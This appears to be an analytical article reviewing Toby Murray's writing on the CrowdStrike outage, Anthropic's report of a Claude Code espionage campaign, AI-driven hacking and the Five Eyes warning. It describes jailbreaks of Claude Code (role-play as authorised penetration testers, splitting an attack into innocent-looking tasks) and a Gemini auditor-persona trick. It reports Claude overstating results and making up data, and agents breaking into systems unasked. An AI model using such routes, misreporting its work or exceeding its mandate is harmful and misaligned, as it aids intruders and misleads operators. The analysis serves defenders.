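# Toby Murray's articles in The Conversation on AI and computer security

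## Who Toby Murray is and what he has written

Toby Murray is a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Melbourne. He also writes for The Conversation, a news site where academics explain their subjects to the public. Most of his articles there follow a security event in the news: a worldwide computer outage in 2024, a report in 2025 that hackers had used an AI system for espionage, and a government warning in 2026 about attacks that use AI. He wrote each of these articles within days of the event, when little evidence was available. Much more has come out since, so it is now possible to check how accurate his judgements were.

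Murray researches how to build computer systems that stay secure under determined attack. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Toby Murray* page lists an honours degree from Adelaide University, an Oxford doctorate and 80 scholarly works. According to Startup Daily's *Toby Murray*, an author biography on a technology news site, he worked for the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, then the Australian military's research arm, from 2002 to 2006, and for the research centre National ICT Australia from 2010 to 2016. He now also directs the Defence Science Institute, which fosters collaboration on defence research in Victoria and Tasmania, according to an article aggregator's profile headed *Toby Murray*. He went on to use maths in his work, although he once thought it was boring, according to a piece in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's research magazine.

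His best-known work is on a device called the Cross Domain Desktop Compositor. Defence organisations keep secret information on networks with no physical connection to the internet. This keeps hackers out but slows down anyone who needs both the secret network and the open one. The device lets a person work across several such networks from one desktop while keeping the networks separate. According to the Defence Science and Technology Group (2021), its scientist Mark Beaumont first built the device purely in hardware. The agency credits later collaboration between Defence, the national science agency CSIRO and Murray with the developments behind the device's "mathematically proven security". This is a stronger claim than passing tests, because a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody has tested.

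The device won the 2021 Defence Science and Technology Eureka Prize for Outstanding Science in Safeguarding Australia, as the Australian Department of Defence (2021) announced that October. Murray shared the award with his Melbourne colleague Robert Sison and, according to the University of Melbourne's *New data security technology recognised by Eureka Prize*, researchers from the University of New South Wales and the Defence Science and Technology Group.

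### His articles and his funding

Searches up to December 2026 turn up five articles by Murray in The Conversation. There may be others.

- 19 July 2024: *What is CrowdStrike Falcon and what does it do?*, an explanation of a worldwide computer outage, written on the day it happened.
- The following week: *CrowdStrike crash showed us how invasive cyber security software is*, on whether the software behind the outage is worth its risks.
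- 17 November 2025: *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, on a report by the AI company Anthropic that Murray found short of detail.
- 12 March 2026, going by the aggregator's list: *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research – we can't let AI take that away*, on AI in the training of researchers.
- June 2026: a response to the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement of 22 June. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

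An earlier article by Murray appeared on Open Forum, an Australian discussion site, in November 2022. In it he argued for limiting how much personal information companies can hold, because hackers cannot steal data that a company never kept. He returns to this concern about privacy in his second CrowdStrike article.

The Conversation asks its authors to disclose their interests. Murray declared no relevant ties under the first CrowdStrike article. Under the November 2025 article, he declared current funding from the Department of Defence and past funding from Google and Facebook. He also declared that he directs the "Defence Science Organisation", which receives state and federal money. His biography has "Institute" instead of "Organisation", so "Organisation" is probably a mistake. The two declarations need not conflict, because the first covers only organisations that stood to benefit from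 an article about CrowdStrike.

The later ties are relevant to his subject because Google competes with Anthropic, whose report he criticised, and the Department of Defence is part of the same government as one of the agencies behind the Five Eyes statement. Murray doesn't give amounts or dates for the company funding, so it is hard to judge how much weight to give it.

### The terms he uses

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system's design or code that an attacker can use. Suppose a clinic's website shows a patient her test results at a web address that ends in her patient number, and the site never checks who is asking. The vulnerability is the missing check, which lets anyone see another patient's results by changing the number.

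An exploit is a method or program that uses a vulnerability to break into or misuse a system. For the clinic, it could be a ten-line script that runs through all the patient numbers and saves every page. A patch is a small change to the software that fixes the vulnerability. Here it would be a line or two that make the site check that the patient number belongs to the person logged in. The exploit keeps working until the clinic installs the patch.

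A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. This is enough for it to answer questions and write computer code. By itself, a language model only produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps. It runs a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works this way.

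The difference matters for security because an agent can carry out an attack as well as describe it. Anthropic reported that the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed files that were not public.

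Guardrails are training and filters meant to make an AI system refuse harmful requests. Murray tested them while writing his November 2025 article. He asked Claude Code to write a hacking program, and it refused.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Murray's two CrowdStrike articles are about a failure of ordinary software, with no AI or attacker involved. They show what he thought was wrong with computer security before he began discussing AI in his articles.

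CrowdStrike is an American security company that sells its Falcon software mainly to large organisations. Falcon is an endpoint detection and response (EDR) product. An endpoint is a computer on the organisation's network, such as a laptop or a server, and EDR software monitors each one for signs of an attack and helps to stop it. Murray explains that the software monitors which programs are running, which files people open and what the computer sends over the internet. If Falcon detects that a computer is communicating with a likely hacker, it has to be able to cut the connection.

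This is why EDR runs with high privilege, meaning permission to see and control parts of a computer that ordinary programs cannot reach. Unlike a word processor, Falcon has to monitor what other programs do, such as what the web browser is sending, and be able to overrule them, so CrowdStrike tied it closely to the core of Microsoft Windows. If a word processor crashes, Windows can close it and carry on, but a failure in the core stops the whole computer because nothing beneath the core can contain it.

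Murray and his colleague Suelette Dreyfus explained what happened a week later in a question-and-answer piece for Pursuit (2024). At 4:09 am GMT on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out an automatic update meant to help Falcon detect some new threats. The update triggered a bug in Falcon, which crashed Windows. When the computers restarted, they hit the same bug and crashed again. CrowdStrike released a fix about an hour later, but the computers couldn't stay running long enough to download it, so IT staff had to repair them by hand.

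According to Murray, the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. It affected banks, hospitals, airports and shop checkouts, among other places. Most home computers were unaffected because few home users have Falcon. Murray found it ironic that the outage hit organisations that had followed security professionals' long-standing advice to install EDR.

His first article gives vendors only one sentence of advice, to be "incredibly careful" with automatic updates. In the second, he calls for much higher standards of accountability for the makers of critical software. He and Dreyfus give practical steps in their joint answers in the *Pursuit* piece. They say a vendor should test an update before release on computers set up in many different ways, because customers' computers vary. The vendor should then send it to a small fraction of computers and widen the release only if nothing breaks.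 If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the computers that crashed and noticed the problem in time, the bug would have crashed about 85,000 machines.

When a vendor releases an update in stages, the last computers to receive it wait longer for protection. In Pursuit, Murray and Dreyfus acknowledge that automatic updates are normally a good thing because they protect computers quickly, but they do not say how long a vendor should wait between stages. For most updates, a few hours' delay seems a small harm compared with an outage on this scale. It would be harder to justify for an update against an attack already under way.

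Customers can do much less, because they often cannot easily turn off automatic updates, and doing so would expose them to new threats. Murray and Dreyfus recommend a recovery plan that lets an organisation keep operating through a widespread outage.

Careful testing makes a bad update less likely, but it leaves Falcon as powerful as before. So Murray also proposes that Microsoft and CrowdStrike work together to make tools like Falcon run "at arm's length" from the core of Windows. A faulty update could then crash the security tool without crashing the computer. He writes that some mechanisms that may allow this already exist, and that competing technology already works this way, though he names no product. He and Dreyfus judged CrowdStrike's own plan after the outage to be sensible, but insufficient because it did not include this separation.

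Murray does not address the objection that a security tool outside the Windows core may detect less of what happens there, and that an attacker who gets into the core may be able to switch the tool off. Whether the separation is worth it depends on how much Windows can safely report to a program outside the core, an engineering question his article does not answer.

The possibility of deliberate attacks strengthens the case for separation. Murray and Dreyfus expected hostile states to learn from the outage that they could compromise millions of critical computers by breaking into CrowdStrike and sending out a malicious update. Releasing updates in stages is a weaker defence against an attack than against a mistake, because an attacker could write an update that works normally during the trial and does its damage later. Keeping Falcon out of the core would at least limit what such an update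 could reach.

Murray also complains that EDR spies on the people who use the computers. He notes that some computer scientists equate it with spyware, the software that criminals install to steal passwords and photos, and that organisations adopted it with little debate about privacy. He still doesn't want them to drop it, because he thinks that would help criminals. His example is the 2022 attack on the health insurer Medibank, in which the hacker spent weeks inside the company's networks undetected. EDR can flag that sort of intrusion, and its records help investigators work out afterwards how the attacker got in.

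He instead wants EDR to collect data in ways that protect privacy. He points to Apple, which he says gathers data from iPhones at scale without invading users' privacy, but he adds that applying such methods to EDR will probably take new research. That seems right, because EDR has to find the specific computer that a hacker has entered, whereas statistics about many phone users can obscure each individual.

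In the long term, Murray would like to reduce the need for EDR by "building software that's reliable and secure in the first place". He writes that Australia is a world leader in engineering highly secure systems, including those that protect highly classified information. The description fits his own prize-winning device, though he does not mention it. He is well placed to know that such systems can work, and he also has a professional interest in demand for them. The article covers the idea in only a few sentences and does not discuss what building everyday software this way would cost or who would pay.

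## The Claude Code espionage report and what it left out

Murray's November 2025 article came out four days after the Anthropic report that prompted it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of hackers used Claude Code to steal information from businesses and governments. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating, closing the hackers' accounts as it found them. The company has "high confidence" that the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. They targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

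The hackers first built software that gave Claude Code its tasks and kept track of the results. After an operator entered a target, Claude Code surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested an exploit. Once an operator approved the break-in, Claude Code collected passwords, used them to reach more systems, and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept notes so that another operator could take over. According to Anthropic, people had to make perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

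Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but it does not explain what it counted. In one example from the report, Claude works for one to four hours and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude works for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People account for about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, well below the 10 to 20% of the work that Anthropic attributes to them overall. The estimate may also leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people did this work and calls it the hardest part of the whole system. The estimate is therefore best read as meaning that AI did most of the hands-on work.

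Anthropic also treats the speed of the requests as proof that the model was working autonomously. It first wrote that the AI made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". A person couldn't have typed every request at that pace, but an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so speed alone can't show how much Claude was deciding for itself.

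### How the hackers got past the guardrails

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around a model's guardrails through what they tell it. (In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.) Murray explains that role-play has worked as a jailbreak since the first days of ChatGPT. In this case, the hackers told Claude Code that it was helping authorised testers check a system's defences.

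Anthropic gives the same explanation but also describes a second method, which Murray leaves out. The hackers hid their purpose from Claude by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. A guardrail that checks one request at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic says it eventually detected the hackers because of their sustained activity.

Role-play is hard to guard against because the same story is often true when other users tell it. Many companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and an honest tester may ask an AI agent for the same help as a criminal. Claude Code refused to write a hacking program when Murray tested it, but this shows only that the guardrails stopped a direct request. He does not say whether he tried again with a cover story.

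Hackers were still using the method in 2026. Google reported that a group it tracks as UNC2814 had used a made-up scenario to get help with vulnerability research, telling its Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor.

### The missing indicators of compromise

Murray's main criticism is that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces of an attack, such as the hackers' tools or the addresses of their computers, that let others check whether they were hit too.

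Suppose a government agency learns that hackers have been breaking into accounting firms. It publishes the internet address of the server that receives the stolen files and a digital fingerprint of the program that sends them. An accountant's office in Ballarat, which has noticed nothing wrong, searches its network records for the address and finds that its payroll server has connected to it at 3 am every night for two weeks. The office then searches the server for the fingerprint and finds the program. It now knows which machine to disconnect and which nights to investigate. If it had found nothing, it could relax a little, but the hackers might have used a different address against it.

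Murray contrasts Anthropic's report with a recent publication on Chinese state-sponsored espionage, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners included detailed indicators. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, made the same complaint as Murray and added that the hackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections".

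Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Anthropic also says that it notified affected organisations. Murray therefore slightly overstates the problem when he writes that defenders cannot tell whether they were victims, because some of them could, but his criticism holds for everyone else. Klein said only that the indicators were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Anthropic may have withheld them because publishing an address warns the hackers to stop using it, but Klein did not say so.

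Public indicators might have helped less than usual. The hackers relied mostly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use, so finding one on a network would be weak evidence of an attack. The addresses of the hackers' computers would have been more useful.

### Whether the gap weakens Anthropic's claims

The missing indicators do little to weaken the claim that AI did most of the work. An address or a program's fingerprint can link two break-ins to the same hackers, but it rarely shows whether a person or a model chose each command. The evidence of who chose them is in Anthropic's records of what the hackers asked and how Claude responded. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US agency, called for this kind of evidence: prompts, code samples and failures. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really sped up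 and how often people had to intervene.

The indicators could still have helped a victim find the intrusion in its own records and publish an independent account, including how quickly the commands arrived. Without such an account, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic, which sells the product involved and recommends in the same report that security teams try AI for defence.

The usual ways of describing attacks also leave out the AI's part in them. Security teams classify hackers' methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. In a 2026 analysis, Anthropic matched all 13,873 of its observations of malicious activity to the catalogue, but found no entry for an AI agent that runs an attack by itself.

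The gap weakens the claim about China more, which Anthropic's report makes without giving evidence. Klein later told CyberScoop that the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that their targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said they also mostly worked from 9 am to 6 pm, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these reasons, and it is also the one others could have checked if Anthropic had published the addresses. Office hours are weak evidence, since other countries share the time zone and hackers can fake a schedule. Klein said he could not reveal everything Anthropic knew.

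Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude Code worked well for the job and the hackers expected their cover story to last. Murray reports the attribution as the company's claim and does not assess it.

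### Why Murray was not surprised

Many programmers use Claude Code because it makes them more productive. Murray reasons that many of the tasks in a break-in are similar enough to programming that Claude Code should be able to do them too. Anthropic agrees that models' coding skills are useful in attacks. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment.

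An unsurprising attack can still be serious. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York universities, calls the attacks themselves "trivial" but worries that AI largely ran the sequence of steps by itself. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubts that it did. She sees "a hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, and thinks existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency.

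Anthropic's report has passages that support both Wilkes and Mitrokotsa. According to one, Claude broke complex attacks down into separate tasks, which fits Wilkes's reading. According to another, Claude carried out specific actions on the operators' instructions while the framework's logic determined when to move from one phase to the next, which is closer to Mitrokotsa's view. Without the framework's code or the hackers' prompts, outsiders cannot work out how the work was divided between Claude and the framework.

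Klein thinks the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. If that is roughly right, a group with a fixed number of skilled hackers could attack many more targets at once, even with only old techniques. Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, thinks Anthropic's account is plausible but probably overstated. He is still concerned because off-the-shelf AI makes espionage easier to start and scale.

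### False reports of success

Murray writes that Claude Code "frequently lied to the attackers", pretending to have finished tasks when it hadn't. Anthropic says more mildly that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Murray also calls this a classic case of hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as true. "Hallucination" is a safer word than "lied", because lying implies an intent to deceive and nothing in Anthropic's report shows one.

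Murray then suggests that these false reports may explain why the hackers succeeded against only a few of their roughly 30 targets. Checking every result must have slowed the hackers down, but a false claim of success does not by itself make a break-in fail. If Claude reports a password that doesn't work, the operator finds out by trying it and can move on.

The low number has other possible explanations. Large technology companies and government agencies are likely to be well defended, and Anthropic was closing the hackers' accounts during the campaign, which may have cut some attacks short. There may also have been more break-ins than the handful Anthropic could confirm. Neither Murray nor Anthropic says how often human hackers get into similar targets, and without that comparison it is hard to call the success rate low.

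### How reliable agents have become

Murray's last reason for caution is that Anthropic's account seems to describe Claude Code as more reliable than it usually was. This is compatible with his view that the attack was unsurprising, because an agent can be good at each step and still fail at the whole job. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time, if the failures are independent. The hackers dealt with this by having people check the work. Klein said that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude started testing them.

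His doubt was reasonable in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the agent should complete half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks around that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

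In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. That November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's original results had shown the time horizon doubling every four months, and the update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

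These results do not show that agents have become dependable in the everyday sense. A model still fails about half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and only some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity. METR does not report a horizon for 99% success, because measuring one would take many more tasks, but it finds that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one. So agents now reliably do many tasks that they would often have failed in 2025, but they still fail at harder ones.

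Hacking suits agents better than many other kinds of work because much of it is easy to check. An agent can tell whether a password works and try another if it doesn't, although every failed attempt risks alerting the defenders. Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. In one test, METR had models design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. An agent may therefore be better at getting into a ministry's files than at recognising which ones a spy agency would want.

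Google's reports on real attacks show a similar change. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described how AI had made hackers more productive at the end of 2025 in tasks such as researching targets and writing malicious software. By September, the group had a case in which AI agents did much more. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes how a hacker, who was probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a team of AI agents there. The agents compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, fixing their own technical problems and switching between internet addresses without an operator.

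The hacker built this system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, a set of instructions and prepared playbooks. A year earlier, Klein had said that building the framework was the hardest part of the espionage campaign. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* gave advice on defending against hackers who use ARTEX and similar penetration-testing agent frameworks. Hackers who can adapt such a framework may no longer need to build their own.

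The September case also shows a limit of the indicators Murray wanted. The agents' traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. Another organisation could not have found the same hackers by searching its records for their addresses, although traces of their instructions or tools might still have helped.

By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that hackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous teams of agents. Its reports are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they succeed, because investigators may never learn of an attack that fails early. Google also sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Still, the six-hour theft was a real attack, and in 2026 some agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

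Murray had allowed for this, writing that even if AI-enabled hacking was "lame" in 2025, defenders would be foolish to assume it would stay that way. Anthropic made much the same prediction. Murray did not say how soon the change would come, but it took less than a year. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told ITPro that criminals would now be drawn to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

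## The Five Eyes warning and Murray's advice to defenders

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six government cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries published a three-page statement for company boards and executives. They warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated, and that the most advanced models would soon exceed what industry expected. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote.

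The agencies recommended that organisations cut unnecessary connections to the outside, patch faster, deal with old systems that no longer get updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a break-in. They admitted that none of this was new, and they gave no deadline for patching and no example of an attack. In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier found the statement more measured than some of the headlines about it, and its advice standard apart from the urgency. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), officials attributed that urgency partly to cheaper Chinese and Japanese models catching up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated.

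Murray's response in The Conversation, published the same month, mostly agrees with the agencies. He goes further than they do on the order in which an organisation should act, and also discusses whether governments should stop advanced models from leaving the country.

### Why weeks are too long

Murray argues that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and write exploits faster, so less time passes between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack that uses it. An organisation that waits weeks to install a patch is therefore no longer safe.

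Suppose a freight company in Geelong takes bookings on a server that customers reach over the internet. The maker of the booking software releases a patch. The patch also alerts attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what changed. The company is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day it installs the patch.

| Exploit exists from | Company installs patch | Days exposed |
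|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Day 21 | 0 |
| Day 3 | Day 21 | 18 |
| Day 3 | Day 7 | 4 |
| Day 3 | Day 2 | 0 |
| 10 days before the patch | Day 2 | 12 |

When exploits took a month to appear, the company could spend three weeks on each patch without harm. If they take three days, the same schedule leaves the server exposed for 18 days. Patching in one week instead of three cuts that exposure by more than three quarters. In the last row, the attackers found the flaw before the software maker did, so the company is exposed for 12 days even though it installs the patch within two.

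A small freight company with exposed systems might once have hoped that nobody would bother to attack it, but that hope is weaker now. In November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ready-made software for running AI agents in attacks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's finding that hackers who use this software can go after more organisations and try more ways in, although their methods and the vulnerabilities they target stay the same.

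The evidence since June supports Murray more clearly on the discovery of flaws than on attacks. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks may take longer to appear in the figures, since victims can take months to notice a break-in.

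In October, the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that signed the Five Eyes statement for Australia, called AI an "unprecedented" threat. It expects more disruptive attacks as hackers find flaws faster and exploit them at greater scale, according to *Australia's Cyber Spy Chief* (Paganini, 2026). According to an AI-generated summary attached to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026), the agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an 80% rise. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure attacks, and the agency may have issued more warnings because it knew of more flaws or had become more cautious. The defence minister, Richard Marles, told the public to update their computers, which is much the same advice as Murray's.

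### What to do first

Murray wants organisations to first find out which computers, software and data they own, which of these an outsider can reach, and what protects them. They should then rank their vulnerabilities by evidence, and test and install patches quickly. He puts buying AI security tools after all of this.

The first step is for an organisation to know what systems it has. Large organisations lose track of servers that a former employee set up or a contractor left running, and those servers go unpatched. "You have to know what you have," one speaker told a security conference in September 2026, according to CIO Dive.

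Ranking vulnerabilities makes fast patching feasible, because patches are coming out at record rates and few organisations could install all of them within days. The US government adopted this approach on 10 June, twelve days before the Five Eyes statement, when CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and let them defer the rest. The deadline for some flaws is three days, according to The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. Agencies have to consider whether a flaw is exposed to the public internet, whether it is on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, whether an attacker could automate the exploit, and how much control the exploit would give.

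The freight company could use the same criteria. It would first patch a flaw in its booking server that attackers are already using and that gives them full control. A flaw in a label printer that only the warehouse network can reach may wait until next month. AI makes the list of known attacks a less complete guide, because a flaw that nobody has used today may have an exploit within days. This is a reason to give more weight to the other three criteria.

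Murray is more cautious about AI tools than the agencies, which want defenders to adopt AI because their adversaries already have. His advice to put the basics before AI tools makes sense for a company that is behind on its patches, since a scanner that finds more flaws only adds to the backlog. But some AI tools help with the basics. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, notes that generative AI can search large amounts of network information quickly, which could help a company find its forgotten servers. Murray's advice is best read as a warning against buying AI instead of doing the basic work.

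### Patching quickly without causing an outage

A company that installs every patch within the hour could crash its own computers with a faulty one, a risk Murray knows well from the CrowdStrike outage. He suggests making testing faster too, so that companies can patch quickly without skipping tests.

The freight company could realistically do this. On the morning of day 1 it could install the patch on a spare copy of the booking server and make a few test bookings. That night it could update the real server, keeping a backup of the old version. This short test would catch a patch that crashes the machine, as CrowdStrike's did, but could miss one that corrupts the month-end accounts. That risk is probably worth taking when attackers are already using the flaw.

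Customer testing would not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, because that update was automatic. Releasing such updates in stages, as Murray and Dreyfus recommended, is still the better safeguard.

Quick testing is hardest to do on machines that cannot easily be shut down, such as a hospital's scanners or the controls of a power station. The Five Eyes agencies single out operational systems with long update cycles as ones where delay adds risk. They also advise isolating systems that don't need to be exposed, which is often all an operator can do until the next maintenance shutdown.

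### Whether to keep advanced models at home

Murray thinks a blanket export ban on the best AI models would be counterproductive, because AI helps defenders as well as attackers and because weaker models can close much of the gap with the strongest ones. A government might want such a ban to stop foreigners from using the best models for hacking.

He compares AI to encryption, exploit kits and cryptocurrency. Encryption protects online banking but also hides criminals' messages. Exploit kits are packages of ready-made exploits that criminals use to break into systems and testers can use to check a client's defences. Cryptocurrency has many lawful users, but ransomware gangs also collect their payments in it.

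Encryption is the most useful of the three comparisons because the United States did restrict its export for much of the 1990s. Software companies shipped weaker versions abroad, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which left them open to attack. But encryption was much harder to contain than the strongest American AI models, since anyone could print the mathematics in a book. Those models run on computers their makers control, so a company can cut off a customer.

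Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that AI currently favours attackers because defenders cannot use it as freely, Martin reported. A hacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the victim's server, whereas a hospital cannot let an agent experiment on its own servers. The NCSC's post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, adds that defenders can still do much with AI agents.

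If Chismon is right, withholding a powerful model from everyone could help defenders on balance, even though they would lose a tool. But this would work only if attackers could not get nearly the same help from another model. Most of the dispute over export limits therefore depends on Murray's second claim, about the gap.

### How far behind weaker models are

Researchers have mostly measured the gap against Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that was 27 years old and some in every major operating system and web browser. It also reported that the model had written sophisticated exploits by itself.

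The research closest to Murray's claim, and perhaps its source, comes from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tried on the best-known flaw found it.

Isolating the code was much of the task, though, because a large program can have hundreds of thousands of files and Mythos had to find the right one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, objects that AISLE's models received detailed context and hints. Fort himself writes that his tests do not show open models finding and using the flaw from start to finish. He later gave six of the models the patched code, and only one consistently recognised that the flaw was gone.

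In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company Semgrep set a harder test by asking five other models to look for vulnerabilities in a whole file. None found either of two flaws that Mythos had found without very revealing hints. AISLE then built a simple program that sends a whole codebase through cheap models without telling them where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program found new bugs in the FreeBSD operating system and that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed them. So cheap models can find real flaws with the right software around them, but they wouldn't necessarily find the same ones as Mythos.

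Attackers also need to exploit the flaws they find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing the discovery of vulnerabilities with the ability to exploit them, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort makes clear that AISLE claims to match Mythos only at discovery. Defenders can do a lot with discovery alone, because they seldom need a working exploit to fix a flaw. AISLE's results are therefore better evidence that defenders can manage without Mythos than that attackers can.

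Newer models soon made the question less important. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that by mid-May the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. OODA Loop's *China has matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, resetting AI race* reported that, according to security researchers, a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI also matched the latest American models at finding bugs, though it lagged behind them in other tasks. In September, a Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and an American export ban cannot reach such models because anyone can download and run them.

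### The case for a head start

The best argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders time to prepare before rivals catch up. Alongside Mythos, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, a group of technology companies that would use the model to find and patch flaws in critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

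In the freight company's case, the last row, where attackers found the flaw first, was the one that fast patching could not fix. If the software maker has a better model than the attackers for a few months, it can find the flaw before they do and release a patch before any exploit exists. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly urges companies and governments to patch the key vulnerabilities that frontier models reveal, and then keep finding and fixing new ones before adversaries can use them.

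The head start was short, with only five weeks between the announcement of Mythos and Schneier's post about GPT-5.5. That may be enough time to patch a web browser that updates itself, but it is very little for a hospital whose equipment needs a technician's visit. Glasswing therefore works best for customers who can already patch quickly.

Access to Glasswing depends on what recipients will do with it, whereas an export ban restricts access by nationality or location. Murray objects to a blanket ban, so he could support a selective programme like Glasswing without contradicting himself.

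The United States tried something closer to a ban in June 2026. A government directive suspended access to Mythos for non-US nationals worldwide, and customers abruptly lost the model, according to Fort, whose company sells an alternative. A rule like that also shuts out an Australian hospital's security team, or a foreign volunteer who maintains software that American companies rely on. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that on 23 June, the day after the Five Eyes warning, the Trump administration was still debating how to release Mythos 5 and a second Anthropic model, Fable 5. Searches up to December 2026 found no account of how the block ended. A newer version of Fable is now public, so the restriction on that line of models evidently did not last.

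### Would the basics have stopped the agents?

Three of the 2026 break-ins that AI agents carried out without being asked are a useful test of Murray's advice because they succeeded for different reasons.

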